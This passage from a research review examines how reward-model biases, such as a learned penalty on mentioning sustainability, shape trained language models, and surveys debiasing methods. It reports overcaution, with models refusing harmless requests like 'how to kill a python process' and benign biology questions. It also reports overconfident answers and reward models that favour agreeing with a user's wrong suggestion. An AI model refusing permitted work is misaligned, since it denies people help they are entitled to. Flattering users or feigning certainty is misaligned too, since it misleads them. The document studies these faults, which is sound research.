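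To separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without disappearing. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, the difference shrank as the data grew, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to overcome it. A reward model based on Qwen, another model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

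Differences also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model. The researchers traced the pattern to the base models, which already gave different probabilities to the same words before any reward training.

The base model can affect how a reward model scores sustainability in two ways. One is through its initial leaning. Language models tend to favour values that include environmental protection, and a reward model that inherits this tendency would start out scoring sustainability somewhat higher. Preference data that penalises the topic would have to offset this, so the resulting penalty would be smaller on every prompt, including those where sustainability is relevant, even if the model were no better at judging relevance. A base model with the opposite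 leaning would make the penalty larger.

The other way is through how clearly the base model distinguishes requested advice from unrequested advice. This affects how much of the penalty applies to the topic itself, as the earlier calculation with different inputs showed.

Either effect could plausibly persist after training on Community Alignment. About a third of its comparisons, roughly 78,000, are in English. That is close to the size of the Skywork dataset, and training on Skywork did not eliminate the difference between the two families. However, the controlled runs used small models and measured one-word answers about achievement and relationships, so they give no estimate for the environment.

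*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect on longer text. Across 977 prompts, reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. In a test that compares an answer from Llama with one from another model, this tendency could look like a preference about content.

### The missing test for sustainability

None of these studies took a reward model trained on Community Alignment and measured how it scores sustainability where the topic is relevant. Movva and colleagues trained such reward models but used them to measure overall accuracy. The missing experiment is fairly simple. For each prompt, a researcher would write a matched pair of answers, one with the topic and one without it, and calculate the reward gap:

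G(x) = r(x, answer with the topic) − r(x, answer without it)

The researcher would average this gap separately over prompts where sustainability is irrelevant and prompts where it is relevant. In the notation of the identification argument, the first average estimates w and the second estimates w + v, so subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of v.

The cleanest version of the test uses the same two answers under two prompts, as RMGAP does. For example, the first prompt might ask what to wear to a formal event, and the second might ask for formal clothes with a low environmental impact. Both answers might recommend a dark suit, with one adding that a rented suit or one made from recycled wool has a lower environmental impact and the other adding something equally useful about fit. Any difference in length or fluency between the answers is the same under both prompts, so it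 can't by itself explain a change in the gap between their scores.

People's choices on the same pairs are again the standard. Suppose people choose the sustainability answer 70% of the time on relevant prompts, which corresponds to a gap of +0.85, and the reward model's average gap on irrelevant prompts is −0.7, about what the win-rate change implies. The last row shows what it would mean if that penalty were absent.

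| Gap on irrelevant prompts | Gap on relevant prompts | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.7 | The penalty has spread in full |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | The model responds to relevance, but too weakly to choose the right answer |
| −0.7 | +0.3 | The model chooses correctly, but part of the penalty may have spread |
| −0.7 | +0.85 | The model is sensitive to relevance, with no sign of spread |
| 0 | +0.85 | The model has no penalty on the topic itself, and the annotators may have been rejecting something else, such as indirect answers |

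A gap of only +0.3 could come from the base model rather than from Community Alignment. To separate the two, the researcher could train two reward models from the same base, one without the comparisons in which the answers differ in sustainability and the other without an equal number of random comparisons. If the gap on relevant prompts were +0.85 for the first model and +0.3 for the second, the sustainability comparisons would account for the difference of 0.55. Repeating both runs with another base model would show how much the result depends on the base model.

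The relevant prompts should include some that never mention the environment. A reward model could pass the test on low-impact clothes by matching words in the prompt to words in the answer. Word matching wouldn't help when a town council asks how to secure its water supply for fifty years. If the gap were +0.85 on prompts that mention the environment and −0.5 on relevant prompts that don't, the model would have learned to recognise when a user asks for sustainability but not when the user needs it without asking.

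Practical help should come first in both answers. A second set of pairs could put the environmental point first, to measure any penalty on moralising separately. The same language model should write or rewrite both answers, so that a bias towards one model's style doesn't affect the gap. He and colleagues also mention a method by Reber and colleagues that rewrites answers twice to correct for imperfect edits.

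The experiment would not have to be large. If gaps varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, 200 prompts of each kind would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish all the rows of the table. A university group could also afford the training, since the controlled runs on Llama and Gemma used models of only two or three billion parameters and about as many comparisons as Community Alignment has in English.

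## Effects on the language models trained with the reward

An error in a reward model reaches users through the policy, and the way developers use the reward can make the error larger or smaller. They usually train the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the model it started as. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write this goal as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

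Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. To compute it, we divide each answer's probability under π by its probability under π₀, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's answers. The number β sets the penalty for moving, in points of reward per unit of divergence. The smaller β is, the further the policy will move for the same gain in reward.

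The policy that best meets this goal is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Z(x) cancels when we compare two kinds of answer whose rewards differ by Δr:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / β)

### How a small penalty removes a topic

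In the invented example, the reward model that failed to learn the interaction takes 0.75 points off any answer that mentions sustainability, even on relevant prompts. Suppose the starting model mentions sustainability in 60% of its answers to a relevant prompt, so the odds of a mention are 1.5, and answers with and without a mention otherwise earn the same reward. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. This lowers them to about 0.33, which means about 25% of answers mention sustainability after training.

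The correct reward model would add 0.85 points for a mention on the same prompt, and mentions would rise to 89%. The two reward models differed by only two percentage points in overall accuracy.

| β | Mentions with the faulty reward (−0.75) | Mentions with the correct reward (+0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 70% |
| 1 | 41% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 98% |

Training divides the reward by β, so any β below 1 magnifies the error. The error also pushes in the same direction every time. Random errors would favour mentioning the topic in some answers and omitting it in others, so much of their effect would average out.

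These figures describe the end point of training, which real training may never reach. Ivison and colleagues used β = 0.01 for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds of a mention by exp(−75), nearly eliminating mentions. A limited number of small training steps will not change a policy that much, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its exact size.

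Best-of-n selection, the alternative to training, keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common uses of reward models. If the penalty is the only difference in reward, the highest-scoring of four answers mentions sustainability only when all four do. With a 60% chance for each answer, the probability of that is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The size of the penalty doesn't matter here, since a penalty of 0.01 would lead to the same choice as one of 0.75.

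In practice the four answers will also differ in quality. If these differences are unrelated to the topic and vary the reward with a standard deviation of 1, the selected answer mentions sustainability about 42% of the time, because a slightly better answer can win despite the penalty. The trained policy's figure would stay at 25%, because the variation multiplies the probability of both kinds of answer by the same average factor.

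Other parts of the reward could offset the penalty. A reward model may give an answer about heating credit for covering emissions, because that makes the answer more complete. With β = 0.5, a credit of 0.5 points leaves a net penalty of 0.25, and mentions fall only from 60% to 48%. They stay at 60% if the credit is 0.75 points and rise to 71% if it is a full point. A reward for accuracy would also help when the question cannot be answered correctly without the topic. But a policy can often earn credit for completeness with other material that carries no penalty, such as a paragraph on boiler maintenance.

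### What the user would see

Suppose someone asks which heating system to install in an old house, and the answer compares a gas boiler with a heat pump on purchase price, running costs, noise and the work involved. All of this is true and useful, but it leaves out emissions, and perhaps also the carbon taxes and building rules that depend on them. Or suppose a company asks how to move its goods across Europe, and the answer compares road, rail and air on price, speed and reliability, but not on emissions. If the company's customers require it to report its emissions, it may notice the omission only after signing a contract.

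Readers can doubt a false statement and look it up, but they can notice an omission only if they already know what should have been there. People who know that are less likely to need the answer. Asking again may not help, since most new answers will leave out the same thing. Fact-checking software will not find anything wrong, because every claim in the answer is correct.

When a reply leaves out a topic, readers may assume that it didn't need mentioning. People made a similar assumption in an experiment on expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. The participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened confidently, with words such as "I'm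 certain it's", and also when it was a plain statement with no sign of confidence either way. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. Most of them evidently took the absence of a warning to mean that none was needed. A trivia game with so few people is only indirect evidence that readers treat a missing topic the same way.

### Overconfident answers

The same paper is a standard reference for the claim that preference training makes language models overconfident. Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models available in 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions. Across prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of confidence or both, the models expressed certainty in 20% of their answers and doubt in 14%. About 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

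To find the cause, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the models trained with human feedback did the opposite. The researchers then scored reply openings with a small public reward model from OpenAssistant. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human preference against doubt in the reward model's training data was much weaker, with expressions of doubt appearing in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones.

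The data showed a modest dislike, but the gap in reward was nearly six points, which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert into a near-certain preference. The comparison is rough because the openings contained no answer, which made them unlike anything in the training data.

Movva and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues as evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the work supports. HH-RLHF was one of four datasets used to train the reward model, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy on any of them. The GPT and Llama models they compared were trained by their developers, and the stages of that training differ in more than the preference data.

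Later work has confirmed the bias in reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five of them, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others plain. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, even though doubt is appropriate when an answer is wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

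The effect on the trained language models is less uniform. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, reports that training with human feedback can make the confidence they state as a number better calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. The review also cites evidence that the same training worsens the calibration of the probabilities a model assigns internally, and that it makes models express doubt in ordinary language less often. A penalty on hedging phrases would explain why they do so less often, without affecting the stated numbers much.

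Adding another term to the reward can counteract the bias. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards for training small models to answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. Models rewarded only for correct answers were the most overconfident, while those whose reward also used a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, were well calibrated.

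However, a better reward can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers before reinforcement learning, even when they were wrong, so training rarely sampled a low value to reward. Calibration improved overall, but the models still mostly stated one of a few high values and had trouble stating lower confidence on hard questions.

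The formula gives the same result for a topic. If the starting model mentions sustainability in only 1% of its answers to a relevant prompt, the correct reward with β = 0.5 raises that to about 5%, whereas a model that starts at 60% reaches 89%. A penalty in one round of training could therefore keep mentions rare even after the reward is corrected, if the next round starts from a policy that has almost stopped raising the topic.

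### Less safety after training on chatbot votes

Ivison and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained a separate copy of the same open model, Tülu 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets by direct preference optimization. Their safety score combines ToxiGen, which checks whether a model produces hateful text when prompted to, and XSTest, which checks whether it refuses 200 unsafe requests while answering 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

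The starting model scored 91.8. After training on votes collected in 2023 by Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), it scored 67.3, and after training on a 2024 set of votes it scored 58.1. With the other 12 datasets, the score stayed between 89.5 and 93.1. The Arena data also raised the model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to about 51, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the drop in the other.

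The researchers repeated the 2023 run with a separate reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the policy on its own answers, scored by the reward model. Safety fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as in the original run. Using a separate reward model reduced the damage in this case but did not prevent it.

Ivison and colleagues suspected that Arena's volunteers preferred toxic answers. Movva and colleagues later found that the volunteers tended to vote against refusals, which supports this suspicion. They also trained a reward model on Arena data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

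The votes themselves went against refusals on prompts where refusing was right, so the policy learned a preference that was already in the labels. The case shows how strongly a preference in the data can change a policy's behaviour, but it is not evidence that a penalty spreads from prompts where it is justified to prompts where it is not.

### Refusals triggered by harmless words

Refusal training offers a closer parallel. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then refuse some harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. It is correct to refuse requests for help in killing someone, but a model trained on those refusals may link refusal to the word "kill".

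In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harm from harmful training requests, kept the rest of the wording, and measured how often a model refused the results. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them.

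Adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training reduced this only to 71%. The refusal rate then fell as the wording moved further from the training examples, to 45% for the loosest paraphrases. One would expect this if the model had learned to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones.

The experiment was extreme, though. In the main comparison, the same model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems after training with the general helpful data, so it must also have learned to refuse almost anything. The researchers also identified refusals by keywords, which can miscount them.

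Less drastic training has a smaller effect. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests then refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 76% of the unsafe ones. Leading models still have this problem. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models, including recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found a strong tendency for models that refused more harmful requests to refuse more harmless ones too.

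A whole subject can also trigger refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) asked several models biology research questions, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of attempts at the 12 questions classed as benign. DeepSeek R1 never refused in 180 attempts with the same standard wording, which included riskier questions. Twelve questions are a small sample, and a developer may have decided to accept such refusals in order to block dangerous questions, so we can't tell from this figure whether training spread the refusals by accident.

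In these cases the models learned from example refusals or from unpublished training, so a preference-trained reward model may have played no part. The models did learn a kind of interaction, since they refused some prompts and answered others, but they relied on the wrong cue. A reward model that recognised relevance only by matching words would make the same mistake with the homeowner who asks about heating.

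### A rewarded habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the setting in which training had rewarded it. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making mentions about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

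The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them.

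The reward favoured goblins, whereas the worry about sustainability concerns a penalty. OpenAI also designed that reward for a particular style, and the company is the only source for the figures. But the case points to a weakness in the formula above, which assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the others. A real policy uses the same network for every prompt. The proportional rise was nearly equal with and without the Nerdy instructions, which is roughly what a main effect would produce, even though the reward depended on the prompt.

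The policy might therefore extend a penalty to prompts where sustainability matters, even if the reward model judged relevance perfectly. If nearly all the training prompts resemble the request for a formal outfit, training repeatedly teaches the policy to leave sustainability out and rarely includes a prompt on which the reward would correct this. Ivison and colleagues note that developers usually take these prompts either from the reward model's training data or from a general pool of expected requests. In the first case, a shortage of relevant prompts in the preference data would harm the training of both the reward model and the policy.

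OpenAI also describes how the habit was reinforced when some of the models' own answers became training examples for later models. The company found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5, which launched without a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. If a topic were penalised instead, fewer mentions in one model's answers would lead to fewer examples mentioning it in the next model's training.

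The omission would also be harder to detect. Staff and users saw the goblins and complained, and the company could then search for the word. A search for "emissions" cannot find answers that should have mentioned them but didn't. To detect the omission, someone has to collect prompts that call for the topic and count how many answers raise it.

Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The instruction, reprinted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, tells the model never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI needed it because training had not taught the model to mention these creatures only when they were relevant.

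### The environmental attitudes of current models

Most language models do not express lukewarm views on the environment when asked, although one might expect them to if reward training had given them a general aversion to environmental topics. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 widely used models 17 questions from a long-running German survey of environmental awareness. Seven of the questions measure emotional concern, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, and ten measure beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits.

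Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the 2024 average for the German population on both scales, and only four scored below it on both. The differences were mostly moderate, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the human average. When asked for recommendations on everyday behaviour, including heating, electricity, transport and food, every model gave advice that would reduce emissions, by between less than one tonne and about five tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person a year.

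These results make it unlikely that current models avoid the topic of the environment whenever it comes up. They are weaker evidence about the penalty in Community Alignment, because the study did not cover what preference data the models were trained on. It also tested only finished models, so a model that scores above the German average might have scored higher before its reward training.

The main difficulty is that every question in the survey raises the environment itself, so a model rating its agreement with a statement about climate change can't leave the subject out. When someone asks for advice on heating, the model has to decide whether to mention the environment. The 60% and 25% in the example result from that decision, and a model could give the same survey answers at either figure. People can be equally inconsistent. Someone who sincerely worries about the climate may help a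 friend choose a boiler and talk only about the price.

The survey's format widens the gap between its results and ordinary advice. Kunkel and colleagues made the models answer with a fixed option or a number and no explanation, whereas advice usually runs to several paragraphs, where covering one topic leaves less room for others. In a test of three models, stating the user's role, such as being a chief financial officer or working for an environmental group, also changed the answers. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by an average of 1.9 points on the two ten-point scales taken together, and those of GPT-5.2 by 0.7. A user who asks about heating only in terms of cost may likewise get a less environmental answer than the survey would suggest.

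Language models that express green attitudes can also have systematic gaps in their answers about the environment. Kunkel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Ven and colleagues, which found that chatbots discussing environmental problems tended to avoid assigning responsibility to powerful economic actors and rarely held investors accountable. A survey score would not reveal these omissions.

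A direct test would be to ask the language model for advice where emissions matter, without naming them, and count how many answers mention them before and after reward training. Fifty prompts would be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 25%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 48%, the result when a reward for completeness offsets most of the penalty for mentioning emissions, would take several hundred.

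## Experiments that change the data or the reward model

A developer who finds a wrong association in a reward model can change the preference data and retrain, or edit the finished model. The clearest experiment on the data used votes from LMArena, whose users tended to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data. Without swaps, the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 8.9%. It rose as they swapped more pairs and reached 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the original model's score.

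The safety questions did not come from LMArena, so labels tied to one feature can change how a reward model scores answers to a different set of prompts. But both sets contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, so they are more alike than a request for a formal outfit and a question about the environment. Even after the correction, the model got more than half of the safety questions wrong, perhaps because many other LMArena pairs still favoured the unsafe answer.

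The same treatment would do harm in Community Alignment, where most of the labels against sustainability probably suit their prompts. In the invented example, an answer that mentions a topic wins 30% of comparisons on irrelevant prompts. Reversing half of the labels on these comparisons at random would raise this to 50%, and the reward model would no longer learn to avoid the digression. Reversing all of them would raise it to 70%, and the model would learn to prefer the digression. Neither reversing labels nor deleting the comparisons would add prompts on which sustainability matters. Deletion would do less damage, but the model's treatment of the topic would then depend on its base model and on what it learned from other topics.

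### Adding comparisons in which the topic matters

Movva and colleagues suggest that developers who know about such a penalty can "sample responses that protect against these undesirable associations". They did not test this or say what the responses would contain. New answers to the old prompts would not be enough, because sustainability is irrelevant to most of those prompts. The developer also needs new prompts where sustainability is relevant, each with one answer that addresses it and one that leaves it out.

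Pairs like the dark-suit answers proposed earlier as a test could also be used as training data. Prompts that never name the topic would be even more useful, because the reward model can't rely on matching words. For example, a homeowner might ask which heating system will still be a sensible choice in twenty years. One answer would cover emissions rules and carbon taxes, and the other would cover maintenance at the same length.

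The developer should also add pairs for prompts where sustainability is irrelevant, in which the answer that mentions it is as concrete as the other answer. In the existing data, answers about sustainability are often preachy, and these pairs would help a reward model distinguish preachiness from irrelevant mentions of sustainability. People still have to label all the new pairs, because a developer who marked every answer that covers emissions as the winner would be training the model on the developer's own opinion.

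The experiment need not add many pairs. Community Alignment has roughly 78,000 English comparisons, and the sustainability feature was active in 13% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, which suggests that about 10,000 pairs differ in the topic. Suppose 100 of these come from relevant prompts and the win rates match those in the invented example. Learning the interaction would then lower the average loss on the 10,000 pairs by only 0.003. With 1,000 more relevant pairs, it would lower the loss by 0.030, so training would push the model about nine times as strongly to learn when the topic is relevant.

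The median annotator completed 67 comparisons, so 1,000 more would be about fifteen people's work. It would be better to spread them over many more people so that a few individuals' tastes don't decide the result. It would be more work to repeat the exercise for community ties, technology, economics and every other topic with a similar penalty, which a developer may have to do. If the reward model learns a general rule about relevance from the first few topics, the later ones will need fewer pairs, but nobody has measured how far this carries over.

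### Ties between equally good answers

A different kind of added comparison asks the model to have no preference. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, define a tie as a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the labels without making an answer better. During training, each answer in a tie is equally likely to appear as the winner. If m is the lead that the model gives one answer over the other, the average loss on the tie is

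−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when m is 0. The pressure to shrink the lead is ½ tanh(m/2), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as m grows. A lead of 0.75 produces a pressure of about 0.18 and a lead of 0.1 only about 0.025, so a tie that the model already scores evenly teaches it almost nothing. The researchers therefore choose which ties to use:

1. They train a policy on the ordinary comparisons by direct preference optimization, which gives each answer an implicit reward.
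2. They take preferred answers and change only their spurious features. Each original answer and its altered copy form a candidate tie.
3. They calculate the model's lead on every candidate and keep the ties with the largest leads in either direction.
4. They train a new policy, from the same starting point as the first, on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties together.

A more computationally intensive version of the third step estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features, accounting for how its other weights would readjust. Some ties increase that reliance. In simulations with a simple model, the estimates were right about whether a tie would increase or reduce it for 99.8% of ties. Selecting by the size of the lead worked nearly as well without this calculation.

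Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. The model's accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

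The researchers knew which features were spurious in both tasks because they had designed the data. They note that the method needs an existing pool of ties and offers no way to construct reliable ones from ordinary preference data. This is the main obstacle to applying the method to a topic. Two answers about formal wear, one with a paragraph on sustainability and one without, are not equally good if users would rather not read the paragraph, or if the user has asked for low-impact clothes. A developer who labelled both pairs as ties would train the model to be indifferent to the topic.

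### Why indifference is the wrong target

Indifference removes the penalty both where it is wrong and where it is deserved. The table compares an indifferent reward model with the two models from the invented example. The last two columns apply the formula for policy training, with β = 0.5, to a starting model assumed to mention the topic in 20% of answers to irrelevant prompts and 60% of answers to relevant ones.

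| Reward model | Accuracy, irrelevant prompts | Accuracy, relevant prompts | Accuracy, all prompts | Mentions after training, irrelevant prompts | Mentions after training, relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises every mention | 70% | 30% | 68% | 5% | 25% |
| Indifferent to the topic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Penalises only irrelevant mentions and rewards relevant ones | 70% | 70% | 70% | 4% | 89% |

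Making the reward model indifferent to the topic lowers its accuracy on irrelevant prompts from 70% to 50%, so users who want a formal outfit still get lectures about sustainability. Accuracy on relevant prompts rises from 30% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Indifference could be a reasonable stopgap for a developer who cares much more about omissions than about digressions, since it at least doesn't change the starting model's habits. The proper target is a conditional preference, which lowers the reward for the topic on irrelevant prompts and raises it on relevant ones.

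*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured a similar trade-off for style. It used the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part and the worse answer does in the hard part. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 88.4% on the easy part and 49.8% on the hard part. An existing correction, which estimates and subtracts the part of each reward due to length, changed these scores to 59.6% and 80.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction had mostly moved the errors from one kind of comparison to the other.

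The paper's own method avoids most of that trade-off but also changes less. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt's wording, and fixes each at its median value. This affects fewer than 2% of the model's neurons. With those neurons fixed, FsfairX scored 89.0% on the easy part and 49.0% on the hard part. In a separate test on RewardBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

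Ties could still serve the conditional target if both answers digress. Suppose a user asks for a formal outfit, and one answer digresses into sustainability and the other into community ties, with the same length and tone. If people find the digressions equally annoying, the answers are a true tie. Training on it would remove any extra penalty on sustainability without teaching the model to tolerate digressions. In the earlier estimate, a general dislike of digressions accounted for 0.41 of the 0.71 penalty on sustainability, so these ties would act only on the remaining 0.30. Moya and colleagues did not test ties between digressions, and the idea fails if people mind one digression more than the other.

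### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the influence of the prompt directly. They reason that if an answer does what the user asked, one should be able to work out the request from the answer alone. For example, one could guess that the user wanted something formal to wear from an answer that suggests a black tuxedo and a bow tie, but would guess a different question from an answer about thrift shops and sustainable fashion.

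They first train a decoder, a simple network, to make this guess numerically. They collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, most of them from three large language models. A sparse autoencoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder learns to use this list to predict the numbers that represent the prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to share what the prompt asked for and differ in length and tone, so training should push the decoder to rely on the shared part. The squared error of its prediction is the answer's Semantic Alignment Score, written s below, so a low score means a good fit.

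The researchers then train the reward model with a modified loss:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)) )

The constant k sets how much fit counts. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better than the other answer, the added term is negative, and the model has to give the chosen answer a larger lead to reach the same loss; if it fits worse, the term is positive and a smaller lead is enough. In theory, the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus k times the answer's score. Only training uses the decoder, and the finished reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input as usual.

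The decoder scored an original answer higher than a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each did so 83.3% of the time, so the repeated answers helped. But the decoder scored the answer people chose higher than the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time. Most human choices between two answers evidently have little to do with fit to the prompt as this score measures it.

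The reward models improved overall. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% with Gemma-2-9B as the base model, and from 72.5% to 74.5% with the 2B version. A test with rewritten answers is more relevant here. The researchers lengthened a good answer in two ways, once staying on topic and once drifting slightly off it. The ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version 50% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the modified one. This result covers only helpfulness questions, and only 100 of them, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

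Of the methods tested on chat answers, this one comes closest to a conditional preference. The added term would lower the reward for an answer about thrift shops when the user wants a formal outfit, because the answer fits badly, and raise it when the user wants low-impact clothes, because the answer fits well. Because the score exists for every prompt, comparisons about cooking or football also help teach the same rule. But the penalty the model learned from the labels would remain. If that penalty is 0.75 points on a relevant prompt and better fit adds 0.5, the sustainability answer still scores 0.25 points lower.

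The method is likely to fail when the user needs to know about a topic they didn't mention. If an answer about heating discusses carbon taxes, the decoder might predict a question about climate policy, and the answer would lose reward for including something the homeowner ought to know. Lu and colleagues report a related problem with safety. A refusal fits a harmful request badly, and the modified 9B model's safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2% even though they switched off the added term when the chosen answer fitted much worse than the rejected one. The 2B model's score fell further, from 83.2% to 79.1%.

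### Editing a finished reward model

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained, and may not have the data or the money to train it again. The audit by Fein and colleagues, cited earlier for its results on hedged answers, also tested a cheap way to edit such a model. A reward model of this type turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of them. To find the direction in which a feature moves h, the researchers average h over answers with the feature and over answers without it, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p, and replace h with

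h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h extends in that direction. With α = 1, the edit removes that part of h completely.

They applied this to five reward models. Three biases yielded, at least in part:

- **Length.** The oldest model favoured long answers to mathematics questions, while several newer ones had the opposite fault and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The edit narrowed the gap in both directions. In a test on other prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to one prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.
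- **Hedging.** All five models penalised expressions of doubt less after the edit.
- **Position.** Accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in a list, with differences of 2% to 28%. The edit reduced this dependence in three of the models.

The cost was small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% with all three edits combined.

The reward models' preference for agreeing with the user resisted the edit. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. When it was right, they preferred the agreeing answer in 60% to 99.6%. The edit could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues also classify the tendency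 to reward text that resembles particular language models' output as resistant. On average, this tendency explained only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for some language models it explained 4% to 16%.

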